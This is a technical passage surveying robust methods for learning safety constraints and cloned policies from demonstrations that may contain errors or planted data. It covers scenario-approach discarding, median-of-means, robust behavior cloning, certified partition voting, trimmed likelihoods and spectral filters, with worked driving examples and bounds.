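One-class classifiers learn a boundary from examples of a single class, and many let some examples fall outside it for a penalty. In *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025) describe a related method that fits a band to the data by minimizing half the band's width plus ρ times the total distance by which points miss the band. For a simple range of speeds, this amounts to trimming. With ρ = 1/3, the method leaves out the highest and lowest of the nine speeds and learns a range of 84 to 95, whether the top entry is 97 or 970.

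An outlier allowance doesn't always work so well. Support Vector Data Description fits a small ball around the examples and penalizes points outside it based on squared distance. If the penalty is set so that at most 50 points can lie outside, each point outside has a weight of 1/50 in the ball's center. A single distant outlier then moves the center about 2% of the way toward itself, even though the outlier stays outside the ball. The farther away the outlier is, the more it moves the ball.

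### Discarding samples with a guarantee

The scenario approach, a method from optimization, bounds how much safe behavior trimming can exclude. Campi and Garatti (2011), in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, consider problems in which each sample imposes a constraint on the solution. For a constraint learner, each demonstration would require the learned set to contain it, and the learner would choose the smallest set that meets these requirements. Suppose d numbers define the set, and the learner discards k of n demonstrations by any rule it likes, so that they end up outside. With probability at least 1−δ, the set excludes no more than a share α of future demonstrations if

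C(k+d−1, k) · Σᵢ C(n, i) αⁱ (1−α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ,

where i runs from 0 to k+d−1 and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The theorem requires the constraints on those d numbers to be convex and the samples to be independent draws from one distribution, which can be unknown.

Campi and Garatti apply this to a strip around a cubic curve that must contain 2,000 points. Five numbers define the strip, and δ is 10⁻¹⁰ in every row.

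| Points discarded | Width of the strip | Guaranteed limit on future points outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.08 | 1.7% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.1% |
| 50 | 2.84 | 6.8% |
| 90 | 2.06 | 9.7% |

The first ten discards narrow the strip by 29%, which suggests that a few extreme points determined much of its width. Discarding 90 points, or 4.5% of the data, gives a guarantee of only 9.7% because of the allowance for chance. With more data, the two percentages converge.

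The guarantee limits only contraction. It bounds how much of the behavior that occurs will fall outside the set, but not how much unsafe behavior is inside it. If a planted demonstration is not discarded, the set contains it and the theorem still holds.

The guarantee's limit on contraction holds up fairly well under contamination. Under Huber contamination, the samples are still independent draws from one distribution, the mixture, so the set excludes at most α/(1−η) of clean behavior, or 9.8% when α = 9.7% and η = 1%. Adversarial replacement breaks the independence, but the limit on contraction still holds if the learner's k discards include every planted demonstration and δ is multiplied by k+1 to allow for overwritten recordings that lie inside the set. The learned set is then the one that the original clean sample would have produced after losing k recordings, some overwritten by the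 attacker and the rest discarded by the learner. The theorem allows any rule for choosing which recordings to remove, so it covers the attacker's choice too.

The rule for choosing discards determines whether they include every planted demonstration. Campi and Garatti mention a greedy rule, which repeatedly removes the sample whose removal improves the result most. An attacker can defeat it by planting two copies of the reckless drive, because removing either one leaves the hull unchanged. Removing samples in pairs would solve this, but the attacker could then plant three copies.

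More recent work on the scenario approach addresses other threats. Campi and colleagues (2025) assume honest training data and consider attacks on the finished system. Their method can widen the band to contain slightly altered versions of the training examples. This adds safety in a prediction task, but it would expand what a learned safe set permits. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) offers certificates for training samples that an adversary has perturbed and for conditions that change after training.

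### The cost of computing depth

Computing the depth of one behavior among n demonstrations takes about n log n steps in two dimensions. Rousseeuw and Hubert give a running time of n^(d−1) log n for the first general algorithm in d dimensions, where d is the number of features. For 1,000 demonstrations with three features, that is a few million steps. With ten features, it is around 10²⁸ steps, which would take a machine that performs a trillion steps per second hundreds of millions of years.

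Computing whole regions is also error-prone. *On exact computation of Tukey depth central regions* (2022) presents twelve points in three dimensions on which one algorithm for halfspace-depth regions fails, although tests had suggested it was exact. The paper gives a corrected version that is exact for every depth and dimension, provided the points are in general position, which rules out duplicate points. Rousseeuw and Hubert suggest adding tiny random errors to data that don't meet this condition.

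Finding a single fairly deep point takes much less computation. For n demonstrations with d features, there is always a point with a depth of at least n/(d+1), and *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg* (2017) describes a fast method that guarantees a depth of n/(4(d+1)³). With 100,000 demonstrations and ten features, the method guarantees a depth of 19, although a point with a depth of at least 9,091 exists.

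Approximate methods can handle more features, and a common shortcut is to check a random selection of directions instead of all of them. Because depth is the minimum over all directions, this can overestimate a behavior's depth but never underestimate it. Overestimates are dangerous because the learner may keep an outlier it should trim. In the triangle example, only about 3% of directions separate the milder outlier at (0.55, 0.55) from the honest demonstrations. A learner that tries 100 random directions has a 4% chance of missing them all and keeping the outlier. With more features, such directions can be much rarer.

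These problems don't arise if the engineers already know the directions of the constraints, as when each feature has its own upper limit. The learner only has to sort the demonstrations along each direction and set the limit at the kth-largest value, which takes a fraction of a second. Every learned limit is safe if fewer than k demonstrations violate any one true limit.

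## Splitting the demonstrations into groups: medians and votes

Depth trimming is slow to compute when there are many features. A faster defense is to divide the demonstrations into groups, learn from each group separately, and combine the results in a way that ignores a minority of outliers. Each bad demonstration can spoil only its own group, so a few bad demonstrations can spoil only a few groups.

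### The median of several means

The simplest version is median-of-means, which averages each group and takes the median of the averages. The nine recorded speeds from the first section, with 97 misrecorded as 970, can be split into {81, 90, 93}, {84, 91, 95} and {86, 88, 970}. The group means are 88, 90 and about 381, so the estimate is 90, the same as it would be without the error. A second entry like 970 in another group would ruin the estimate.

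For clean data, the number of groups depends only on the failure probability δ. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) uses about 8 ln(2/δ) groups, or 43 for δ = 1%. With contaminated data, the number of groups must grow with the dataset. De Juan and Mazuelas (2025), in *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination*, require more than 2ηn groups, so that an adversary who replaces ηn of the n points can corrupt fewer than half of the groups. At η = 1%, each group must therefore have fewer than 50 points, even if the dataset has millions.

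They prove that for any distribution with a finite variance, the error in standard deviations is at most of the order of

√(ln(2/δ)/n) + √η.

More data shrinks only the first term. At η = 1% the second term is 0.1, before constants, and no estimator can improve on its order for all such distributions. Median-of-means does better on symmetric data, where the second term is of order η. On skewed data with light tails, its second term is of order η^(2/3), which is worse than the trimmed mean's η√ln(1/η). At η = 1% these are about 0.046 and 0.021. Median-of-means does worse here because the median of the group means differs from the true mean when the data are skewed, and small groups don't average away much of the skew.

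### Robust Behavior Cloning

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state by minimizing the average of −log π(a|s) over all recorded state-action pairs. A pair to whose action the policy assigns almost no probability has a very large loss, so a few such pairs can dominate the training. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) replaces this average with a median over groups of pairs, called batches. The paper assumes an adversary who may overwrite any fraction η of the pairs.

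Robust Behavior Cloning randomly splits the N pairs into batches of size b, with b no larger than 1/(3η). Let ℓⱼ(π) be the average loss of policy π on batch j. The method looks for

π̂ = argmin over π of max over π′ of medianⱼ [ ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′) ].

Here π′ is a policy chosen to do better than π on the median batch. The expert's policy is one possible choice of π′, so π can't score well unless it predicts the actions in a typical batch about as well as the expert's policy does.

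The limit on b ensures that at least two thirds of the batches are clean, because the ηN corrupted pairs can spoil at most ηN batches and there are at least 3ηN. At η = 10%, the limit, 1/(3η), is 3.3, so a batch can have three pairs. A dataset of 60,000 pairs then has 20,000 batches, of which the adversary can spoil at most 6,000. At η = 20%, the limit is 1.7, so each batch is a single pair and the method no longer averages anything. Above one third, even a batch of one pair is too large, although the paper's definition of corrupted demonstrations allows any η below one half.

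Finding the exact solution is impractical for neural networks, so the algorithm approximates it. In each round, it reshuffles the pairs into new batches, computes the loss difference for each batch, and picks the batch with the median value. It then adjusts π to lower the difference on that batch and π′ to raise it. Corrupted pairs usually have extreme losses, so they seldom end up in the chosen batch.

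### Reading the theorem closely

The main theorem assumes a finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. It measures how much the learned policy differs from the expert's in each state, on a scale from 0 to 1. With high probability, the average squared difference is at most of the order of

ln(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where τ is the final value of the objective. Liu, Tang and colleagues describe this as nearly the same error as ordinary cloning on clean data, but that is true only of the first term. The second has a part of order 1/b, which they equate with η, and a part due to imperfect optimization. More data doesn't remove either. At η = 20%, where b is 1, 1/b is also 1, which is already the largest possible squared difference.

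The error in this theorem is averaged over the states that the expert visits, so a policy with an error of order η can still be completely wrong in a fraction η of those states. If 1% of the records show merging in heavy rain and an attacker overwrites all of them, the median batch hardly changes, because nearly all of its pairs come from other situations.

A second theorem bounds the loss in return, the total discounted reward, by the order of

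(1/(1−γ)²) · √(ln(|Π|/δ)/N + τ).

With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 10,000. If η is 1% and we set all constants to 1, the bound is at least 1,000, which is uninformative because the return can't exceed 100 when rewards are between 0 and 1. The bound becomes informative only when η is below about (1−γ)², or 0.01%. Ordinary cloning also has the square in its bound, because one wrong action can lead to unfamiliar states where further mistakes are likely. No method can avoid the square with recordings alone.

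Other grouping methods also leave an error that depends on the corruption. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), the learner collects batches of rewards and next states before updating its estimates of each action's value. Its guarantees match those of the ordinary method except for a bias caused by the corruption. When only the rewards are corrupt, no method can achieve a bias of smaller order.

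### Experiments that measured reward

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested Robust Behavior Cloning on a simulated hopper, two-legged walker, half-cheetah and four-legged ant. They used 60,000 pairs from trained experts and corrupted between 0 and 20% of them at random, replacing the actions with either extreme or random values. Ordinary cloning deteriorated badly, while the robust method nearly matched the expert on all four robots, which is far better than its theorem guarantees. In another test, they corrupted 15% of the pairs and varied the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Ordinary cloning did not reach the expert's level even with 80,000.

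Liu, Tang and colleagues also compared Robust Behavior Cloning with Noisy BC, which Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) proposed in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*. Noisy BC trains repeatedly and weights each state-action pair by the probability that the previous policy gave to the action. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, describe this as seeking the major mode of the data, meaning its most common pattern of behavior. Robust Behavior Cloning earned more reward than Noisy BC, especially with small datasets. Liu, Tang and colleagues explain that if the first policy has already learned from the outliers, reweighting strengthens their influence. They add that reweighting can also suppress an informative honest example if the policy gives its action a low probability.

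The robust method must compute the loss of every pair before each update. It took 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary cloning on clean data to reach 95% of the expert's performance. On the hopper, it took 368 seconds compared with 88.

The experiments measured reward but not constraint violations. A robot can earn as much reward as its expert while breaking a speed limit that the reward ignores. The corruption was also spread evenly over the data, which is the easiest case for a median. An attacker would probably concentrate it in a few dangerous situations.

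A median could also protect a constraint learner, although Liu, Tang and colleagues don't try this. Suppose we split the 100 detours and one forbidden shortcut from the earlier example into ten groups of ten detours, with the shortcut added to one of them. The shortcut rules out the constraint only in that group. In each of the other nine groups, the data are about 500,000 times as probable with the constraint as without it. The median therefore favors the constraint, and that would change only if about half the groups contained a shortcut.

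### Votes that come with a certificate

Voting makes it possible to calculate how many bad examples a particular decision can withstand. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) assign each training example to one of k groups using a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns the example's contents into a number. They train a classifier on each group and return the answer with the most votes. Because an example's group depends only on its contents, inserting one example doesn't move any others to a different group, as it could if groups were assigned by position in a list.

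Adding or deleting an example therefore changes at most one vote. Each changed vote narrows the winner's lead by at most two, so if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result can withstand

⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

additions or deletions, minus a small correction if ties favor the runner-up. With 50 groups and a vote of 35 to 15, the certificate is 10. Replacing an example counts as a deletion and an addition, so this covers five replacements. The guarantee also works in reverse, which matters if the data in hand are already poisoned. If they differ from the clean data by at most ten additions or deletions, training on the clean data would have given the same answer.

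The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions that at least half of the test images can withstand while still being classified correctly.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
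| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Small photographs (50,000 images) | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Small photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs (39,209 images) | 50 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of groups, so large certificates need many groups, and adding groups leaves each classifier with less data. Twenty images per group are enough for a useful vote on handwritten digits, but even 200 are too few for photographs.

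If an attacker can change only the labels, every classifier can safely learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own group. The predictions for half of the test photographs then withstand 392 changed labels, with an accuracy of 89%. This method helps with mislabeling when a dataset has both safe and unsafe labels, but not with planted trajectories.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by reusing each example in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, improve the certificates by dropping the assumption that one changed label can flip a classifier's vote. They calculate how many changes each classifier can withstand,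 then find the fewest changes that would overturn the whole vote. For one type of very wide neural network trained on the photographs, ten groups withstood a median of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 groups withstood only 173. In some tests, a single model trained on all the data had better certified accuracy than the vote, so splitting isn't always worthwhile for a learner that is already robust.

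### Certified policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to offline reinforcement learning. It assigns whole trajectories to groups, trains a policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. If the leading action is more than 2K votes ahead in some state, adding or deleting K trajectories can't change what the system does there. COPA also certifies a lower limit on the total reward, which it finds by searching every sequence of actions that an attacker could cause.

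The lead is often smallest in critical states, such as when the ball is about to reach the paddle in a video game. Wu and colleagues therefore also try adding up votes from several recent steps. This helps in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where the best action rarely changes between steps. In Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, and in a highway driving simulator, voting on each step separately is often better.

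Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare COPA with a method that adds carefully measured noise during training, so that a few trajectories have little influence on the resulting policy. COPA used 50 groups, and both methods used the same basic learning algorithm. At similar levels of reward, these were the average numbers of changed trajectories that an action could withstand:

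| Game | Trajectories in the data | COPA | Noise during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 976 | 10.1 | 58.7 |
| Breakout | 3,648 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The noise method also has fewer restrictions. COPA's reward certificate works only for environments without randomness and for a limited set of actions, and its search grows so quickly that it covered only 400 of Freeway's usual 2,000 steps. Robustness lowers performance in both methods. In Freeway, they scored about 16.5 points, compared with 20.1 for training without noise.

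These certificates guarantee that an action stays the same, but not that it is safe. If the policies have learned to tailgate from clean data, a large certificate means only that a few planted trajectories won't stop them from tailgating.

### Requiring m of k learners to agree

A majority vote treats admitting an unsafe behavior and excluding a safe one as equally bad. A stricter rule for safe sets is to split the demonstrations into k groups, learn a safe set from each, and admit a behavior only if at least m of the k sets contain it. The rule and the calculations below are newly derived from the partition argument.

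Suppose that a group with only safe demonstrations never admits anything unsafe. Then m−1 planted demonstrations reach at most m−1 groups, so an unsafe behavior gets at most m−1 votes. The attacker therefore needs at least m planted demonstrations, and with m = k the rule withstands k−1 of them. Replacing a safe demonstration with a planted one counts only once, because deleting a safe demonstration never helps to admit something unsafe.

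The convex hull satisfies this condition, but neural-network constraint learners often don't. If three of these learners accept some unsafe behavior even when trained on clean data, an attacker needs only m−3 planted demonstrations to get that behavior accepted.

In the triangle example, we can divide the demonstrations into ten groups, each with one of the ten demonstrations from every corner, so that every group's hull is the full triangle. If the reckless drive at (1, 1) replaces a demonstration inside the triangle, its group's hull becomes the whole square, but (1, 1) gets only one vote out of ten. Requiring m votes recovers the triangle exactly for any m from 2 to 10. With m = 10, the rule still works with nine copies of the reckless drive and fails when each of the ten groups has one.

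Trimming at depth 10 gives the same result in this example. For convex sets in general, trimming at depth m is at least as good as the vote, because it admits everything the vote admits and gives the same protection against expansion. If the hulls of m separate groups contain z, every halfspace that contains z also contains a demonstration from each of those groups, so z has depth at least m.

The difference is large when the groups are random. If each demonstration is equally likely to go into any of the ten groups, each group has a 35% chance of getting none from a given corner. The ten groups almost never all get one, so m = 10 would exclude the corners. With m = 5, each corner stays in the learned set about 98% of the time, but the rule withstands only four planted demonstrations, compared with nine for trimming at depth 10. Engineers can avoid much of this loss by distributing similar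 demonstrations evenly among the groups. The protection against expansion doesn't depend on how they form the groups.

Checking one behavior by voting is fast. A computer solves a small linear program for each group, which is easy even with ten features, where exact depth is impractical to compute. Planning is harder because the behaviors with at least m votes may not form a convex set, so a planner may have to search the overlap of every combination of m groups. There is only one combination when m = k, but there are 252 for five groups out of ten and about 10¹⁴ for 25 out of 50.

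The demonstrations can also be grouped by who supplied them. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends partition certificates to data whose items depend on one another, as long as poisoning any one object affects only one group. For driving data, this suggests putting all of a driver's trajectories in the same group, so that the reckless driver who supplied 300 of 1,000 trajectories spoils one group instead of all of them.

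### Less data for each learner

Splitting makes every learned set smaller. If demonstrations are spread evenly over the triangle, the hull of 1,000 of them misses about 1.5% of the triangle's area on average. The hull of 100 misses about 10%, and the hull of ten misses 53%. If ten groups of 100 must all agree, they exclude more than 10%, because a behavior has to be in every hull. With more features, the hulls need more demonstrations. In ten dimensions, a hull of fewer than 11 demonstrations has no volume.

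*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this tradeoff is largely unavoidable. It conjectures that if a learner needs g clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can withstand at most a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/g. If this is true, voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor.

If the m-of-k rule needs g demonstrations in each group, N demonstrations make N/g groups. An attacker who plants ηN demonstrations can put one in every group once η reaches 1/g, however large N is. CoCoRL needed around 200 demonstrations in its driving simulator, so with groups of that size the rule can guarantee protection only when η is below 0.5%. The annotator's collection in the first section is above that limit, at about 0.6% unsafe.

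Accidental unsafe demonstrations are easier to withstand than an attack at the same rate, because several often fall into the same group. About 69% of random groups of 200 from that collection contain an unsafe demonstration. With 100 such groups and m = 80, the chance that enough groups are affected to admit an unsafe behavior is only about 1%, even if every accidental demonstration supports the same behavior. But this requires 20,000 demonstrations, and the rule still excludes any safe behavior that fewer than 80 groups support.

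## Filtering and reweighting suspect demonstrations

Splitting the demonstrations among several learners leaves each with less data. A filter instead keeps them in one set, scores each one, and removes or gives less weight to those with the worst scores. It is hard to find a score that separates bad demonstrations from good but unusual ones.

### Trimming an average

Some learners need only an average from the demonstrations, such as the demonstrators' mean cost under a soft constraint. The trimmed mean estimates it with an explicit guarantee. Oliveira and colleagues let an adversary replace a fraction η of the n values and trim k values from each end, where

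k = ⌊ηn⌋ + ⌈ln(4/δ)⌉.

If the honest values have standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1−δ the error is at most a constant times

σ√η + σ√(ln(4/δ)/n).

This has the same order as the bound for median-of-means. With 1,000 demonstrations and η and δ both at 1%, k is 16, so the estimate ignores 32 values. The two terms are then 0.1σ and about 0.08σ.

Trimming works poorly when costs are usually zero and occasionally large. In the earlier example of a soft constraint, nineteen of twenty trajectories have a cost of 0 and the other has a cost of 5, for an average of 0.25. Dropping the highest and lowest values gives an average of 0, and a learner that set its threshold at 0 would forbid the policy that produced the data.

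*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) applies the trimmed mean to the rewards recorded for each state and action in reinforcement learning. The method protects against false rewards but not false demonstrations, and it takes η as an input.

### Fit, drop the worst, refit

When a demonstration is more than a single number, a filter can score it by how well a fitted model predicts it. Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, analyze an old procedure of this kind. A generalized linear model predicts a label from a weighted sum of features. For driving, the features could describe the traffic and the label could be the gap that the driver leaves. The procedure has four steps:

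1. Discard the ηn examples with the largest labels.
2. From the rest, keep the (1−2η)n examples that the current model makes most probable.
3. Refit the model to those examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops improving noticeably.

An example dropped in one round can return in the next. The procedure may not find the best combination of examples and model, but Awasthi and colleagues prove that it still stops close to the true model. For linear regression with noise of standard deviation σ, the error is of order ση ln(1/η), or 0.046σ at η = 1%. Earlier analyses of such procedures gave error bounds of σ√η or worse, and no method can reduce the error below the order of ση. The proof requires a number of examples proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/η², where d is the number of features. With ten features and δ = 1%, that is about 146,000 examples, ignoring constant factors.

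This guarantee covers only corrupted labels. An attacker who plants whole trajectories also chooses the situations, and an example with extreme features can pull the model toward itself until the example no longer fits badly. Awasthi and colleagues therefore filter the features first, which requires knowing how the honest features vary together (their covariance).

### A trimmed likelihood for constraints

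The same idea could help a learner of hard constraints, for which one bad demonstration gives the right constraint a likelihood of zero. For a candidate constraint C, let I_C(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ obeys C and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z(C) be the sum of e^r(τ) · I_C(τ) over all trajectories. A trimmed learner would choose

Ĉ = argmax over C of max over S of Σᵢ [ r(τᵢ) + log I_C(τᵢ) − log Z(C) ],

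where S is any set of n−k demonstrations and i runs over S.

In the earlier example of 100 detours worth 9 points and one shortcut worth 10, with k = 1, if C forbids the shortcut, the learner drops the shortcut demonstration and the 100 detours have probability 1. With no constraint, even the most likely choice of 100 demonstrations has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. The trimmed learner therefore correctly forbids the shortcut.

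Fitting the model, dropping the worst-fitting demonstration and refitting would not find this answer. The first fit uses all the demonstrations, including the shortcut, so it can't forbid the shortcut. Without a constraint, the model gives the shortcut a probability of 73% and the detour 27%, so the worst-fitting demonstration is an honest detour. The procedure drops that detour and keeps the shortcut, which rules out the constraint again. The learner must instead check, for each candidate constraint, whether at most k demonstrations break it.

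A graded constraint avoids this trap in this example. At the balance point derived earlier, the model takes the shortcut as often as the demonstrators do, once in 101 trips. The shortcut now fits worst, and after the learner drops it, nothing keeps φ from falling.

For the trimmed likelihood to work, several things would have to hold:

- No more than k demonstrations may break the true constraint. With k = 1, two shortcuts veto it completely.
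- The forbidden behavior must be tempting. If the planted behavior earns only 4 points, the trimmed likelihood favors forbidding it by a factor of only about two, which a modest preference for fewer constraints would cancel.
- Honest behavior must not be both rare and rewarding. Forbidding anything lowers Z(C), so the learner tends to use up its allowance even on clean data. If one of 101 honest drivers takes a scenic route worth 8 points and the rest take the detour, the learner forbids the scenic route, by a factor of more than 10¹³.

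A trimmed constraint likelihood modifies the likelihood in Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). That paper lists a similar goal as future work, which is to learn constraints that demonstrations generally respect without first isolating the demonstrations that respect them. A brief literature search found no test of a trimmed constraint likelihood.

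### Weighting whole demonstrations

*Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights together with the policy. For any set of weights, the method takes the most random policy whose features match those of the weighted demonstrations. It then looks for the weights that make this policy least random. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the designer trusts.

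Suppose two drivers turn left at a junction and one turns right. With M = 3, all three demonstrations count, so the policy must sometimes turn right. With M = 2, the right turn loses its weight, because discarding it makes the policy fully predictable, while discarding a left turn leaves the policy split between left and right. With M = 1, keeping only the right turn is just as predictable as keeping only left turns, so the criterion no longer identifies the bad demonstration.

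On a 5-by-5 grid, the method gave equal weight to two correct demonstrations and none to adversarial or random ones. The policy's accuracy was still only 83% with adversarial demonstrations and 92% with random ones, compared with 100% when all were correct. In two simulated control tasks, the policy maintained its performance when a minority of demonstrations were adversarial but became almost random once they outnumbered the correct ones. The method could handle even a majority of random demonstrations, which were easier to detect because they contradict one another as well as the honest data. Planted demonstrations that agree with each other lack those internal contradictions. These tests were small and evaluated a cloned policy rather than a learned constraint.

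### Outliers that show up only as a group

When demonstrations have many features, bad ones can do a lot of damage without any of them looking extreme. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain this with data from a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction. In d dimensions, a typical honest point is about √d from the mean. If d is 10,000, that distance is 100, so a filter can't discard points that far away without discarding nearly everything. If 1% of the points are bad and all lie 100 away in the same direction, they move the average by 1. In general, removing distant points leaves an error of order η√d, where η is the fraction of bad points.

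Spectral filtering finds the direction in which the data vary most. The bad points in this example raise the variance in their direction from 1 to about 100, which is easy to detect. The filter removes or discounts the points that lie farthest out in that direction, then repeats the calculation until no direction has an abnormal variance. It also removes some good points, but designers can ensure that it removes more bad points than good ones. Bad points scattered in random directions survive, but they mostly cancel out in the average.

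The remaining error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. It is of order η√ln(1/η) if the honest data have a known covariance and few extreme values, and σ√η if we know only that their standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. Both bounds are the best possible up to constants. The number of samples needed does grow with the number of dimensions, and the first bound requires on the order of 100 million samples for 10,000 features and η = 1%.

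*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) extends the method from estimating averages to training models. It fits a model and computes each example's gradient, the direction in which that example would push the model's parameters. It then removes examples whose gradients stand out along the direction of greatest variation, and refits. If the gradients of the uncorrupted examples have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, Sever reaches a point where the true average gradient is at most of order σ√η, regardless of d. In a spam-detection test with 1% corruption, Sever had an error of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for other filters and 3% on clean data.

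Trimming gradients one parameter at a time is simpler but scales less well. Liu, Li and Caramanis (2019) prove in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation* that this method tolerates a contamination rate of order 1/(√s · ln(nd)), where n is the number of samples, d is the number of parameters, and s is the number of parameters that matter. For s = 100 and n = d = 1,000, that is about 0.7%, ignoring constant factors.

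According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, robust training amounts to estimating an average gradient robustly at every step. The gradient of the graded constraint likelihood includes an average over demonstrations, so Sever could in principle protect it. Sever would work best while φ is still low for the planted behavior, because once training raises φ, the gradient is close to zero and Sever has little to detect.

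A filter designed to protect an average may not protect a learner that uses the convex hull. In the triangle example, suppose the 70 interior demonstrations all lie at the center, and the adversary replaces one with the reckless drive at (1, 1). The average moves by less than 0.01, but the hull doubles in area. The data vary most along the triangle's long side, and in that direction the reckless drive is exactly in the middle, while the honest demonstrations at (1, 0) and (0, 1) stand out. Rescaling the features by the covariance of the honest data would expose the reckless drive, because the variance toward (1, 1) is about 26% higher than it should be, but the engineers would have to know that covariance.

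### Attackers who know the filter

Filters assume that bad data look different from good data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that stronger attacks break common filters by violating this assumption. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters, including ones based on training loss, nearest neighbors and distance from the center of each class. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam detector's error from 3% to 24% despite the filters. These tests assumed an attacker who knew a lot, including the clean data and the training procedure. Older attacks not designed to evade the filters failed against them, so a filter that stops a naive attack may still offer little protection.

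They also found that poisoned examples can have a low loss under the model they helped train. This is especially bad for trimmed likelihoods, because dropping the worst-fitting examples may remove honest ones instead. The shortcut in the earlier example has this effect without an attacker planning it.

Trimming more heavily is not always safer. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, proves that when only labels are corrupt, ordinary training has a breakdown point of 1/n for the networks studied. Averaging only the h smallest of the n gradients raises it to (n−h+1)/n. With 1,000 examples and h = 900, an attacker needs 101 bad labels to cause breakdown instead of one. This assumes that the attacker chooses the labels before training and cannot change them later. If training trims half the data, an attacker who controls half the examples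 and can adapt them during training can cause the honest half to be discarded, which can leave the network arbitrarily far off. Few attackers have that much access to a fixed dataset, but a company that keeps retraining on uploaded drives gives them more opportunity to adapt.

Some planted data contain no outliers for a filter to detect. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) found in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* that policies cloned from slightly poisoned demonstrations performed almost normally in ordinary tests but were highly vulnerable to attack.

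Filters can also make the opposite error and remove valid demonstrations that are unusual. A model of normal driving predicts a rare emergency stop poorly, so a filter may reject the stop as if it were a reckless maneuver. Lowering the filter's threshold to catch subtler attacks removes more of these valid demonstrations.

### Choosing the contamination rate

Most of these methods need an upper bound on η or something that plays the same role. The table compares the methods, ignoring constants and the error that more data would remove.

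| Method | Error due to contamination | At η = 1% | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | σ√η | 0.1σ | η |
| Trimmed likelihood, linear regression with corrupt labels | ση ln(1/η) | 0.046σ | η |
| Removing distant points | η√d | 1 if d = 10,000 | Typical distance of honest points |
| Spectral filter, few extreme values | η√ln(1/η) | 0.021 | η and the covariance |
| Spectral filter, bounded spread | σ√η | 0.1σ | η and σ |
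| Sever (error in the gradient) | σ√η | 0.1σ | σ |
| Weighted demonstrations | No bound | None | M, the number to trust |

If the assumed corruption rate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the error is larger than necessary. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) gives a method for choosing the rate for estimates such as means. The method runs the same algorithm with several assumed rates and picks the lowest rate whose estimate is consistent with those from all the higher rates.

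Suppose an algorithm estimates the average speed on a road with an error of at most 16, 8, 4 or 2 km/h when the assumed corruption rate is 16%, 8%, 4% or 2%, provided that the true rate is no higher than the assumed one. The estimates are 92, 90, 91 and 98 km/h, respectively. If the true rate were at most 2%, the last two estimates could differ by at most 4 + 2 = 6 km/h, but they differ by 7. The method therefore rejects the 2% estimate and chooses 91. Its error is at most three times the bound the algorithm would guarantee if the designer knew the smallest listed rate that is at least the true rate.

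This requires a known error bound for each assumed rate, which constraint learners rarely have. It also requires knowing the spread. Jain and colleagues show that when the rate η and the spread σ are both unknown, no estimator can always keep its error near σ√η, because a small group of unusual values may be either genuine or planted.

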